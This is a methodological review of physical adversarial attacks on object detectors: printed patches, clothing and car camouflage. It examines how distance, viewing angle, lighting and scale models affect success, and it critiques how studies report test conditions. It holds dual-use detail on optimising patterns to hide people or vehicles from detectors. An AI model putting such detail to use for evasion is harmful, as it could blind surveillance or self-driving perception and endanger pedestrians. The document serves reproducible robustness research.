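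At long range, the detector has less evidence that a sign is there, so less interference is enough to hide it. A poster has to supply all the evidence for a detection itself, and it supplies less as it takes up fewer pixels in the image.

To make their posters work over a wider range of distances, Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another. The optimisation changed the whole poster when it appeared small in a simulated view, and only the centre when it appeared large. The whole poster seen from far away and the centre seen from close up are similarly small shapes in the image, so both patterns target the part of YOLOv3 that detects small objects. The researchers considered this part the easiest to fool because it uses few pixels. On a cloudy day, the poster succeeded in more than 80% of frames when viewed head-on at distances up to 25 m.

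Newer patterns still work better at some distances than at others. The printed patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* worked best when the volunteer stood 1 to 1.5 m from the camera.

### Why patterns fail at medium and long range

Patterns that hide people from detectors usually stop working beyond short distances. Cheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to how attackers simulate distance. Attackers usually just shrink the pattern's digital image and paste it onto a small picture of a person. Real photographs differ from these simulated images in several ways, and the differences grow with distance.

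Air scatters some of the light from the object and adds light from the sky, so distant colours drift towards the colour of the sky. Cheng and colleagues model this as:

observed colour = true colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here β depends on how hazy the air is. The camera's blur also matters more at long range because it has a fixed size on the sensor. It barely affects an object 800 pixels wide but can wipe out much of the pattern on an object 20 pixels wide. The camera's software also sharpens the picture and changes its contrast and colours.

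Cheng and colleagues built a simulator of these effects with only 15 adjustable values. To set the values, they printed 45 images and photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 m over five days. They then compared simulated and real photographs of nine other images. The simulator's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from simply shrinking the images grew from about 0.11 to 0.16. When they removed the software effects, the camera blur and the air from the simulator one after another, the average error rose to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, so no single effect accounts for the gap between the simulator and simple shrinking.

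Better simulation also showed that improving a pattern for one distance can make it worse at another. Up close, an attacker can use both the pattern's fine texture and its coarse shapes, but from far away only the coarse shapes are visible. The conflict arises if the coarse shapes that work at 40 m differ from those that work at 4 m.

Cheng and colleagues optimised two patches in the same way from different random starting points. In digital tests, one did better at long range and the other at short range, and their average success rates over all distances were 56% and 43%. So the distance at which a patch works best can depend on its random starting point.

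To address this, they assigned different distances to different levels of detail. They first optimised the patch mostly for long distances, which fixed its coarse shapes. They then optimised it mostly for short distances, with a penalty for changing those shapes. They also used smaller pieces of the patch for the short-distance views, so those views had less influence on the overall design. These steps raised the average digital success rate to 73%.

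For the physical test, volunteers held the patch, printed on a 72 × 50 cm sheet of paper, at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The researchers ran three trials, each with a different person in a different place, and took about 30 photographs at each distance per trial. The patch succeeded if YOLOv5 did not detect the person with at least 50% confidence. It succeeded in 74% of cases on average, compared with 5% for a patch of random coloured blocks.

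The earlier method that Cheng and colleagues started from had a success rate of 22%. Adding the realistic simulation raised that to 65%, and separating coarse from fine detail raised it to 74%. Making the colour and noise changes in Expectation over Transformation 3 and 10 times as strong lowered the older patch's success rate to 10% and 8%. Random variation seems to be a poor substitute for the changes that distance causes.

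The tests stopped at 41 m because detectors begin to miss people without a patch beyond that distance. With the 1,920-pixel camera from the stop-sign example, a person 1.7 m tall at 41 m would be 69 pixels high, and the 50 cm side of the patch would be about 20 pixels wide. Shrinking the image would reduce these to 23 and about 7 pixels.

They then repeated the test at eight new distances, this time with results for people without a patch:

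| Distance | Missed with the patch | Missed with no patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 39 points |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 41 points |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 98 points |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 93 points |
| 28 m | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| 38 m | 73% | 2% | 71 points |
| 45 m | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| 50 m | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The patch averages 76% over the eight distances, but YOLOv5 also missed people without a patch in 16% of cases, nearly all at 45 and 50 m. The perfect score at 50 m is therefore almost no evidence of the patch's effect. From 5 to 38 m, where the detector almost always found people without a patch, the patch averages about 74%.

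Even this patch, which Cheng and colleagues designed to work at every distance, works better from far away. It hides nearly everyone between 15 and 28 m but fails more than half the time at 5 and 9 m. Perhaps this is because the two-stage optimisation fixed the coarse shapes at long range first. The test used only three people in three places, so the figure at any one distance could easily shift, but the gap between roughly 40% and more than 90% is too large to dismiss.

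### What changes with angle

Moving the camera to the side squeezes a pattern only horizontally, so whether a detail stays visible depends on its direction. At 10 feet and 60°, one pixel of the shrunken image covers about 0.55 cm of the stop sign vertically but 1.1 cm horizontally. Horizontal stripes 1 cm wide would still be almost two pixels thick and would show, while vertical stripes of the same width would be narrower than a pixel and would blur together.

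Lu and colleagues' 2017 paper includes a small early test of angle. They moved a camera around a printed, altered stop sign at a distance of about 20 cm. YOLO labelled the sign a toilet from one angle and a stop sign from all the others. It always recognised the clean sign. The alteration therefore worked only within a narrow range of views, which a car would pass through in a moment.

Zhao and colleagues found that their stickers for hiding a stop sign worked better at 60° than head-on, where the camera sees the most of the pattern. Averaged over 5 to 25 m, the stickers succeeded in 83% of frames at 60° and 60% head-on. YOLOv3's ability to detect a clean sign did not drop much as the angle grew, so they attributed the result to their method rather than a weakness of the detector.

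Counting detections may make the method look better than it is, because the count does not show how close the detector was to missing the sign. If the detector's confidence in the clean sign fell from 95% to 60% at a wide angle, it would still detect the sign every time, but a much weaker pattern would be enough to hide it.

The effect of rotation also depends on the axis. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a patch indoors. It kept working when they turned it by up to 40° about the x or y axis but stopped working beyond 20° about the z axis.

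A flat patch disappears when the camera sees it edge-on. Clothing with a pattern all over avoids this, because some of the pattern always faces the camera. Cheng and colleagues had clothes made from their pattern and tested them at the same seven distances. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 76% of cases from the front and back and in 61% from the side. With an older pattern designed to work from any direction, the rates were 37% and 46%. With ordinary clothes, they were close to zero from every side, so the patterns caused the missed detections.

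### Patches on a screen

Most of these tests change more than one thing at a time. When a volunteer walks from 5 m to 15 m, their posture also shifts and the paper bends. Bagley and colleagues avoid these differences by using a screen and cardboard cut-outs, so every patch appears at exactly the same size, position and angle.

They used six cut-outs: the musicians Pitbull and Taylor Swift, the actors John Cena, Danny DeVito and Will Ferrell, and Dwight Schrute, a character from the television series *The Office*. They compared their two superpixel patches with an older patch, and used the blank screen and the random-noise patch as controls.

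For each video frame, they took the detector's highest score for a person, then averaged those scores for each patch. A lower average means a stronger attack. Unlike a count of successes and failures, which they did not use, this average doesn't require choosing a threshold and shows how close the detector came to missing the person.

As the camera moved back, the detector's scores generally fell even with the blank screen or the noise, because it had fewer pixels of the person to work with. The adversarial patches also became less effective. The superpixel patches beat the older patch at most distances, which fits the idea that flat areas of colour survive colour mixing better.

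However, the trend was far from smooth. In a number of cases, a patch's effect spiked at a particular distance. Bagley and colleagues conclude that physical attacks tend to be erratic, and suggest that losses in the camera and the surrounding light may be responsible. Light seems the less likely cause because the laboratory was built to control it. The screen may also have contributed. Its pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and produce moiré patterns that change quickly with distance. Paper has no such grid, so some of the spikes might not appear with a paper patch.

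Bagley and colleagues expected a V-shaped graph of score against viewing angle, with the lowest score head-on and higher scores towards both sides. Their results matched this only roughly. The patches often kept much of their effect at the widest angles, even though they appeared warped and showed less surface to the camera.

The geometry makes this less surprising. At 45° to the side, the widest angle they tested, the patch keeps 71% of its apparent width, and at 20° above or below, it keeps 94% of its apparent height. Moving the camera from the nearest position, 2 m, to the farthest, 9 m, shrinks the patch much more, to 22% of both its apparent width and height. Tests at 70° or 80° would probably show a clearer drop.

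The cut-outs also make the angle test unlike one with real people. A cut-out is flat, so at 45° the person appears to shrink to 71% of their width along with the patch, whereas a real body has depth and hardly narrows at all. The detector may therefore recognise the cut-out less reliably than a person in the same place, even with a blank screen. A screen also gives off its own light, and its brightness and colours can change with the viewing angle in ways that those of printed paper do not.

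Bagley and colleagues designed the apparatus to compare patches. These limits matter less for that than for predicting where a patch on a shirt would work, because every patch faces the same conditions. They also tried one superpixel patch and the older patch on real people, who moved about, turned and stretched out their limbs. Both patches hid the person some of the time but failed in most cases where the person had moved or turned.

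## How is lighting varied and measured?

Bagley and colleagues concluded that even patches that performed well were sensitive to light, but they gave no lux value for their light-controlled laboratory, so another group could not set up the same light. Researchers usually report distance in metres and angle in degrees, but they often describe light with words such as "dim" or "normal". Lighting also has several properties that can change independently.

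### What changes when the light changes

Lux measures the light falling on each square metre of a surface, so a reading depends on which way the surface faces. If a lamp moves from straight in front of a sign to 60° to the side, at the same distance, its light spreads over twice the area and the illuminance halves. A meter therefore has to face the same way as the sign. *Does architectural lighting contribute to breast cancer?*, a 2006 paper on how much light reaches the eye, estimates that under downward-pointing ceiling lamps the eye gets about one-fifth of the light that a horizontal surface does. If a researcher lays a meter on a table under such lamps and reads 400 lux, a sign on the wall may get only about 80 lux.

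The direction of the light also affects where shadows fall. Suppose one half of a printed sign receives 50,000 lux of sunlight, while a post shades the other half down to 10,000 lux. White paper that reflects 80% of the light will look darker to the camera in the shaded half than mid-grey ink that reflects 20% does in the sunlit half. The camera also records the edge of the shadow, which isn't part of the printed design.

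The colour of the light changes how the pattern's colours appear. Red ink reflects mostly red light, so under a blue lamp it looks almost black. Lux doesn't measure the colour of the light. It weights each wavelength by how sensitive the human eye is to it, with a peak in the green, so a bluish lamp and a yellowish lamp can both measure 200 lux and give the camera quite different colours.

Glare depends on the surface of the print. Glossy paper acts partly as a mirror, and a white spot covers the pattern where the camera catches the lamp's reflection. The spot moves when the camera moves, even if the illuminance stays the same.

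A picture's brightness also depends on the camera's exposure time, its lens opening and how much it amplifies the signal. With automatic exposure, the camera adjusts these settings, so a sign can look about equally bright at 100 lux and 1,000 lux, though the picture taken at 100 lux usually has more noise. With a fixed exposure, the picture gets brighter as the light does, until pixels clip, meaning they reach their maximum value.

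Clipping destroys the lighter parts of a pattern first. If the exposure is fixed so that a surface reflecting all the light would just reach the maximum value the camera can record, then under four times as much light, every surface that reflects more than 25% reaches that maximum, ignoring any adjustments the camera's software makes. White, yellow and light grey areas all become the same white, and only the dark parts of the pattern remain.

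### Typical light levels

Two studies of human eyesight give useful reference values for light levels. Bhandary, Dhakal and colleagues (2021), in *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions*, measured light with a lux meter at 13 indoor and outdoor places in Hyderabad, India, for research on short-sightedness. Marié, Moger and Brasselet (2026), in *Improving filter recommendations*, studied sunglasses in Paris, using a light sensor mounted upright, like a road sign, on the front of each participant's glasses.

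| Place | Illuminance | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Room with one fluorescent lamp | 14 lux (median) | Bhandary and colleagues |
| Room with rows of ceiling lamps, much like an office | 209 lux (median) | Bhandary and colleagues |
| Shade of trees, summer afternoon | 370 lux (median) | Marié and colleagues |
| Open playground, cloudy day | more than 1,000 lux | Bhandary and colleagues |
| In the sun, sensor facing away from it | 10,700 lux (median) | Marié and colleagues |
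| In the sun, sensor facing it | 47,700 lux (median), 90,200 at most | Marié and colleagues |

Offices are often brighter than the second row suggests, with about 300 to 500 lux on the desk. Other measurements are on the same general scale. *Identifying chest-worn light logger adherence*, a validation study of wearable sensors, found a geometric mean of 202 lux across 45 indoor environments and 10,241 lux across 21 outdoor ones, some completely overcast.

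Light levels in these places differ by a factor of several thousand, far more than distance varies in most sweeps. In the 2017 sweep, the longest distance to the stop sign was only eight times the shortest.

### One scene under one lamp

In one of the more careful tests of light, Schack and colleagues lit a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors with a household lamp that can change colour. They varied the light from 4 to 61 lux, checked it with a light sensor, and kept the camera's exposure time fixed. To check that the results did not depend on one camera, they repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second webcam.

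Their main patch can go anywhere in the scene and is meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting any objects. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), average precision averaged over the kinds of object, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

Dimming the light made little difference to the printed patch. When the image became bright enough to clip, though, the patch stopped working, and the detector's mAP rose to its value for the scene without a patch. A copy inserted into the image by software kept the same effect over the whole range of brightness, so testing brightness only in software would have missed the failure.

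Schack and colleagues don't explain why the two differ. The print may be part of the reason. They found its colours were less saturated and its edges less sharp in a photograph than in the original file, and paler colours merge into white sooner.

The patch failed at no more than 61 lux, which is darker than an ordinary office, because the exposure was set too high for that light. A camera with automatic exposure might record the same patch without clipping at 1,000 lux, while one with a badly set exposure might clip at 20 lux. The result is good evidence that clipping can disable a patch, but it doesn't establish the illuminance at which this will happen with another camera.

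They set the exposure to give a natural-looking image at "15 nits", but nits measure the light leaving a surface, while lux measures the light arriving at it. White paper that gives off 15 nits receives roughly 60 lux, almost the top of their range, so they may have meant 15 lux. They also found that the sensor readings did not match the brightness calculated from the images, and rescaled the range of 4 to 61 lux to about 68 to 243 lux to compare the physical and digital tests. The workshop version of the paper labels two example photographs 110 and 196 lux. A reader could easily think the second shows office lighting, but the sensor in the room never read more than 61 lux.

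A different patch, which has to overlap the object it hides, gave less tidy results. The table shows how confident YOLOv5 was in each object with the patch on it, so a lower number again means a stronger attack:

| Light | Person | Bottle | Plant | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lux | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 | not given |
| 10 lux | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
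| 35 lux | 0.04 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

More light made the patch better at hiding the person and the bottle but much worse at hiding the racket, so a test on the person or the racket alone would give a misleading picture of how light affects the patch. Schack and colleagues suggest that this patch suffered less from clipping on most objects, but they think the difference needs more testing. The table gives clean values only for normal light, so readers can't tell how much of each trend comes from the detector itself.

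### Coloured light

For the colour tests, they changed the lamp's hue, measured as an angle on a colour circle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. The main patch failed between about 200° and 300°, from blue to violet and magenta. YOLOv3's performance was steady at every hue, so the lamp was not simply impairing the detector. When they changed the hue in software instead, the patch was only slightly affected, and at different hues, between 150° and 200°.

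They then tried to imitate the lamp in software as closely as possible. They trained a small neural network to estimate the changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue that would turn a photograph taken in ordinary light into one taken under the coloured lamp. YOLOv3's mAP with the patch was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 under the imitation, a discrepancy they put at about 64%. The patch therefore looked far more effective in software than it was in the room.

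Some of that gap probably comes from the imitation. The network was trained on 23 of only 28 photographs, and its output still differed noticeably from the real pictures. It needed all four adjustments to imitate a single added lamp, which shows that changing a lamp's colour changes more than hue.

The results for the second patch support the same conclusion. When the app's hue setting went from 42° to 43°, YOLOv5's confidence in the bottle fell from 0.35 to 0 and its confidence in the person fell from 0.60 to 0.31. One degree of hue is a tiny change, so something else, perhaps the lamp's brightness, probably changed too. The app's hue value is a lamp setting, not a measurement of the light that reaches the patch.

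### Rotation changes the light too

The main patch is also the one that Schack and colleagues rotated, and it lost its effect faster when turned about the z axis than about the x or y axis. Turning the patch about x or y tilts it away from the camera and changes the angle at which the lamp's light hits the paper, so both illuminance and glare can change. Turning it about z spins it like a wheel and barely changes the light. The faster loss about z therefore seems to come from the orientation of the pattern, even though its makers had included rotation in the optimisation.

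Spinning had less effect on the patch that overlaps its object, and the bottle stayed hidden at 60° in either direction. Tilting weakened the patch more in some cases. A 30° tilt about the x axis raised YOLOv5's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.13 to 0.77. Because the lamp was fixed, tilting changed both the view and the lighting, so the test can't separate their contributions to that rise.

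### Strong, normal and low light

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, compared vehicle camouflage patterns in "strong", "normal" and "low" light. They printed each pattern on stickers, covered a 1:24 scale model car with them, and took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern from all sides. R-PGA is their method, and DTA, ACTIVE, GCAC, GRAC and RAUCA-E2E are earlier ones. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, averaged over all the viewpoints.

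| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| GRAC | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the control, YOLOv3 detected the ordinary car equally well at all three light levels, so the changes in the other rows come from the light's effect on the patterns.

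GCAC's results show how much the choice of light can matter. In normal light the detector scored 0.23 against GCAC, nearly the same as against ACTIVE and RAUCA-E2E. In low light it scored 0.82 against GCAC, close to its score on the unaltered car, but only 0.40 against ACTIVE. Testing only in normal light would have made GCAC and ACTIVE look about equally effective. GCAC's average of 0.56 doesn't describe its performance in any of the three conditions.

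R-PGA ranks first in every column, though the order of the other patterns changes. It had an advantage in this test because it was designed for changing light. Its 3D model of the car separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it, which let its designers optimise the pattern under many simulated lights. Even so, the detector's average precision against R-PGA doubled from 0.18 in normal light to 0.36 in low light.

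Lou and colleagues show that these patterns are sensitive to light. They give no lux values for the three conditions, so other groups can't tell how dark a room has to be before GCAC stops working.

### Dim, bright and changing light for a robot

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that turns images from a camera on a robot's wrist into arm movements. The robot has to reach a target, a soup can in setting A and a cube in setting B. The adversarial object is a cube or cylinder with a printed texture that draws the arm towards the object.

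One study ran its test at three dim light levels, at two bright levels, and under changing light from an LED monitor. It counted how often the robot failed to reach its target and how often the robot went to the adversarial object instead.

| Light | A: missed the target | A: went to the object | B: missed the target | B: went to the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, three levels | 67–70% | 50–53% | 60–63% | 47–50% |
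| Bright, two levels | 73% | 53–57% | 67% | 50–53% |
| Changing | 50% | 37% | 50% | 33% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the attack stays consistently effective in all these conditions, which is fair for steady light, where the rates barely change. Under changing light, the object attracted the robot about two-thirds as often as under steady light. The rates are consistent with 30 trials per condition, so one trial changes a rate by 3.3 points. A difference of a few trials could be chance, but the drop appears in both settings.

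The share of missed targets fell under changing light. The table has no clean control, so it does not show whether changing light alone makes a robot miss its target, but that effect would have raised the share. The share may have fallen because each flicker alters the texture's colours while the arm is moving, so the texture pulls the arm less steadily than in constant light.

In simulation, dim light had a larger effect than bright light. Over 500 trials per condition, the robot went to the object in 79% of trials under standard light, 77% in bright light and 68% in dim light. The tables give no lux values for the simulated or real "dim" condition, so the two may differ.

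### Why words are not enough

Published results conflict on whether more light helps or hurts an attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed patches became less effective as the light rose from level 1 to level 5. *SwitchPatch* also worked better in poor light than in strong daylight, which is less surprising because it relies on projected colours that sunlight can overpower. Yet most of the camouflage patterns on the model car were weakest in low light. In the same room, the effectiveness of the tennis racket patch and the bottle patch changed in opposite directions.

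All of these results could be correct. Level 1 in one laboratory may be brighter than "normal" in another, and level 5 may have clipped the image or just lit it well. Without lux values and exposure settings, readers cannot place the results on one scale, and a failed replication would be weak evidence against any of them.

Descriptions such as "outdoors, daytime" cover a wide range of light levels. At the same place in Paris, the median reading was about 4.5 times higher facing the sun than facing away from it, so a sign's orientation can greatly affect how much light it receives, even on one sunny afternoon. Bhandary and colleagues found that median outdoor light was 2.4 times higher on sunny days than on cloudy ones. Location made a much larger difference, with a median of 9,300 lux in the open playground and 11 lux in a yard enclosed by four buildings.

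Measured light levels make a claim easier to judge. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), whose attack targets road-sign classifiers, reports success rates by lux. The rates were mostly above 90% at light levels under 3,000 lux for US signs and under 2,000 lux for German signs, except in the hardest scenario. These limits are typical of a cloudy day and far below direct sunlight.

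In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), the researchers used a projector to put patches on a model car. They tested three projectors, three distances, three angles and three light levels (100, 200 and 400 lux), for 81 runs in all, and named the light meter they used. The median drop in the detector's confidence was 12.7% at 100 lux, 10.6% at 200 and 8.9% at 400. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance, found no significant effect of light (p = 0.33), and the researchers concluded that the method is robust to varying light.

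That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The median fell at each step, and 27 runs at each light level could easily miss a moderate effect when distance alone moved the median from under 1% to 77%. The light levels were also all indoor ones. The system optimised a new patch during every run, so the test measured how well an attacker can adapt to the light, not how well a fixed patch works when the light changes. The paper does report the lux values, so readers can see the limits of the result.

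### What a reproducible light sweep records

A lux value alone is not enough to rebuild a test, because it leaves out the colour and direction of the light, the glare and the camera. A researcher who wants others to be able to repeat a light sweep could record the following for each cell:

| What can vary | What to record |
|---|---|
| Illuminance | Lux at the object's surface, with the meter facing the same way as the surface; readings at several points if the light is uneven; the meter's model |
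| Colour | Type of lamp and its colour temperature or spectrum; a photograph of a grey card or colour chart in the same place |
| Direction and shadow | Position of each lamp relative to the object; outdoors, the date, time, place and the direction the object faces, from which anyone can work out the sun's position |
| Glare | Paper and finish of the print; whether a bright reflection covers part of the pattern |
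| Camera | Model, exposure time, lens opening, amplification and white balance, and whether each was fixed or automatic; the share of clipped pixels on the object |

Bhandary and colleagues zeroed their light meter with its cap on, then averaged three readings in each condition. Outdoors, a cloud can change the light between the clean photograph and the attacked one, so taking a reading with each photograph is safer than taking one for the whole session.

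The choice between fixed and automatic exposure depends on the purpose of the test. A fixed exposure shows what the light itself does to the pattern, as in the clipping experiment. Automatic exposure is closer to how a camera on a car or a building works, but it can hide a change in light altogether or turn it into a change in noise. Running the sweep both ways would separate the effect of the light from the effect of the camera's exposure adjustment, but would require twice as many photographs.

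Each light level also needs its own clean control and some repeats. Pictures can differ even when nothing in the scene changes. In the projector study, three cameras each took four pictures of a still scene in a controlled laboratory, 30 seconds apart. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. Many of those differences may be too small to affect a detector, but they could change a borderline result.

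## How do researchers choose the ranges they test?

The maximum camera distance varies widely between published tests. Some keep the camera within 1.5 m of the object, and others place it more than 30 m away.

The comparison below covers nine tests, mostly from 2025 and 2026. In the oldest, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021), researchers stuck printed patterns on people's foreheads to fool a face-recognition model. Three tests use patterned clothes that hide the wearer from a detector. *AdvReal* (2025) is aimed at self-driving cars, *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) imitates cameras on roadside poles, and *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses video filmed from a drone. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), researchers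 stuck patches on a printed stop sign and ran the detector on a QCar, a small research car with its own camera and computer.

| Test | Object | Distances | Angles | Light | Cells | Photographs per cell | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Forehead sticker, 13 × 5.8 cm | 0.5 m | Up to 5° sideways, 2° up or down | 3 levels | 6 per person (3 light levels, 3 more facial expressions) | About 35 video frames | None |
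| Cheng and colleagues | Paper patch, 72 × 50 cm | 7, from 3.5 to 41 m | Not varied | Not varied | 7 | About 90 | Detectors miss ordinary people beyond 41 m |
| *AdvReal* | Patterned shirt and trousers | 2, 3 and 4 m | Full turn in 10° steps, tested separately | 2 levels | 6, plus 36 steps of the turn | About 37; 10 videos for the turn | None, but it lies inside the optimisation range |
| *The Outline of Deception* | Road sign on A4 paper | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0° and 15° to either side | Daylight | 9 | 2 per type of sign | None |
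| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Worn patch, 24 × 24 cm | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0° and 30° to either side | Not varied | 9 | 20 | Near, medium and far range in surveillance |
| D’Urso and colleagues | Stop sign with a patch in 3 sizes and 3 places | 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90 m | Not varied | Not varied | 45 per patch design | 15 seconds of video | None |
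| Huang and colleagues | Patterned clothes | 5 to 30 m, walking | About 9.5° to 45° from above; full circle tested separately at 3 m | Good and poor | Continuous | Video; 10 sets for the circle | Imitates roadside cameras |
| Yan and colleagues | Patterned shirt and trousers | Not reported | Not reported | Outdoors | Not reported | Drone video | Imitates drone reconnaissance |
| Lou and colleagues, simulated test | Full-size car | 5, 10, 15 and 20 m | 0° to 90° from above, in 10° steps | 6 kinds of weather | 240, before moving round the car | Views from around the car | A comprehensive test |

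Only the simulated sweep varies distance, angle and light in combination. Simulated photographs are easy to produce, and the physical tests are far smaller. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) has the same gap between simulated and physical testing. Its simulation covers a car from eight elevations and in 2° steps all the way round, for a total of 1,440 views. It describes its photographs of real model cars as taken from "various angles and distances".

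### Converting small tests to full size

A distance of 0.5 m can stand for very different things, because many researchers test a small copy of the object. An object's width in pixels depends on the ratio of its real width to its distance, so the two can shrink together:

full-size distance = test distance × (full size / tested size)

Lou and colleagues photographed 1:24 model cars, as did the gradient-calibration study. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) used a 1:18 car, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a 3D-printed sedan 18 cm long. The table shows what a given distance corresponds to at each scale.

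| Tested object | Full-size object | Multiply by | Example | Distance needed to imitate 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign filling the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet | 76 cm stop sign | 3.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 m stands for 1.8 to 5.4 m | 13.8 m |
| 1:24 model car | Car | 24 | 20 to 50 cm stands for 4.8 to 12 m | 2.1 m |
| 1:18 model car | Car | 18 | 20 to 50 cm stands for 3.6 to 9 m | 2.8 m |
| 18 cm printed sedan | Sedan 4.7 m long | 26 | 20 to 50 cm stands for 5.2 to 13 m | 1.9 m |

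The three distances in *The Outline of Deception* are equivalent to viewing a full-size stop sign from 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 m. The 2017 stop-sign positions extended to 40 feet (12.2 m), and an A4 sign would appear the same size at 3.4 m.

The attack in that paper, which prints its pattern as a thin ring round the edge of the sign, worked less often as the camera moved back. The researchers suggest that the small print and the loss of image quality with distance were partly responsible, but that seems doubtful as a full explanation. If the phone's 3,072-pixel-wide pictures cover 60°, the A4 sheet is about 370 pixels wide at 1.5 m. The classifiers shrink every crop to 128 pixels, so the ring, which is about 4% of the image's width, ends up about five pixels wide at every distance. Focus, camera noise or small differences in cropping may have mattered more.

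Researchers who photograph scale models have to convert the camera's height to full scale, though angles stay the same. A phone held 30 cm above a table and 50 cm from a 1:24 model car points down at about 31°, which corresponds to a camera 7.2 m above the road. To reproduce the view from a car's camera 1.4 m above the road, the lens has to be less than 6 cm above the table. Photographs taken standing up correspond to the view from a bridge or a drone.

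D'Urso and colleagues measure their patches by the share of the image they fill, which gives another way to convert test distances to road distances. At 0.30 m, the large patch filled about 14.2% of the image. A square patch filling that share of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image is about 543 pixels wide. With a 60° field of view, a patch on a 76 cm stop sign could look that large only within about 2.3 m, because the patch can't be wider than the sign. By the same calculation, the longest test distance, 0.90 m, corresponds to at most 7 m.

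The conversion preserves the object's size in pixels and, if the model is accurate, the perspective, but little else. A printing fault 0.1 mm wide on a 1:24 car corresponds to one 2.4 mm wide on a real car. There is also too little air between the camera and the model to add haze. Scale models are harder to use with infrared cameras, which record heat. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested two full-size Mercedes cars because a model car has no engine and is made of different materials, so it gives off heat differently.

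### Ranges that imitate a use

Researchers base the ranges they test on the use they want to imitate, the range over which they optimised the pattern, the positions used in an earlier paper, the size of the room or the print, or the limit of the detector. Some give no reason. A reader can check most of the stated reasons with a little arithmetic.

Huang and colleagues give the best-documented case of choosing test ranges to imitate a real use. They mounted a Hikvision surveillance camera with an 87.6° field of view 3 m up indoors and 5 m up outdoors, and had a person walk from 5 to 30 m away. The downward angle from a camera 5 m up to the person's feet is 45° at 5 m away and 9.5° at 30 m, which matches the range they report. The angles to the chest, where much of the pattern is, are about 37° and 7°.

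Their full-circle test fits the imitation less well. They ran it outdoors with the camera 5 m up and report a distance of 3 m between camera and person. This can't be the straight-line distance, because the camera would be more than 3 m above the head of a person 1.7 m tall. If it is the distance along the ground, the camera's line of sight to the chest was about 51° below horizontal, steeper than any view in the walking test. The results at different azimuths may therefore not hold for someone 20 m away.

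*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also names surveillance as its use, and describes 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m as typical near, medium and far ranges. These distances are shorter than is typical for the cameras that Huang and colleagues imitate. A camera 3 m up is at least 1.7 m from a patch on someone's chest, even when the person stands directly below it, so none of the three distances could occur. Through the same lens, a 24 cm patch is 160 pixels wide at 1.5 m and 24 at 10 m. These distances would suit a door intercom or a camera at a ticket gate.

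Yan and colleagues give drone reconnaissance as the application, but they report no distances, heights or angles for their drone footage, so readers can't tell whether the drone filmed as it would in reconnaissance or from a few metres away. During optimisation they simulated elevations from 2° to 18°. A drone 20 m up sees a person at 18° from about 62 m away, and at a steeper angle when it is closer.

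Zhu and colleagues chose a wider range of viewing angles than their application requires. They wanted their stickers to hide a car from every side and from every elevation between 0° and 90°, because earlier infrared attacks on model cars worked only within 30° to either side and at 0° elevation. They justify the work as a matter of safety for self-driving cars, but the cameras on those cars rarely see another car from above. The overhead views would matter for a drone or a camera on a bridge.

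### Why a roadside camera's range does not suit a car

The sweep by Huang and colleagues sensibly imitates a roadside camera, which looked down at 7° to 37°. It does not include the angles a carmaker would need to judge whether the same clothes could hide a pedestrian from a car. A car's camera sits about 1.4 m above the road, almost level with a pedestrian's chest, so from 5 to 30 m away it views the chest at an angle of about 1° or less.

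The distances are also wrong. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 m to stop from 30 mph and about 58 m from 50 mph. At 50 mph, it has to detect the pedestrian from nearly twice the longest distance in the sweep. At the shortest distance, 5 m, detection comes too late to stop from either speed.

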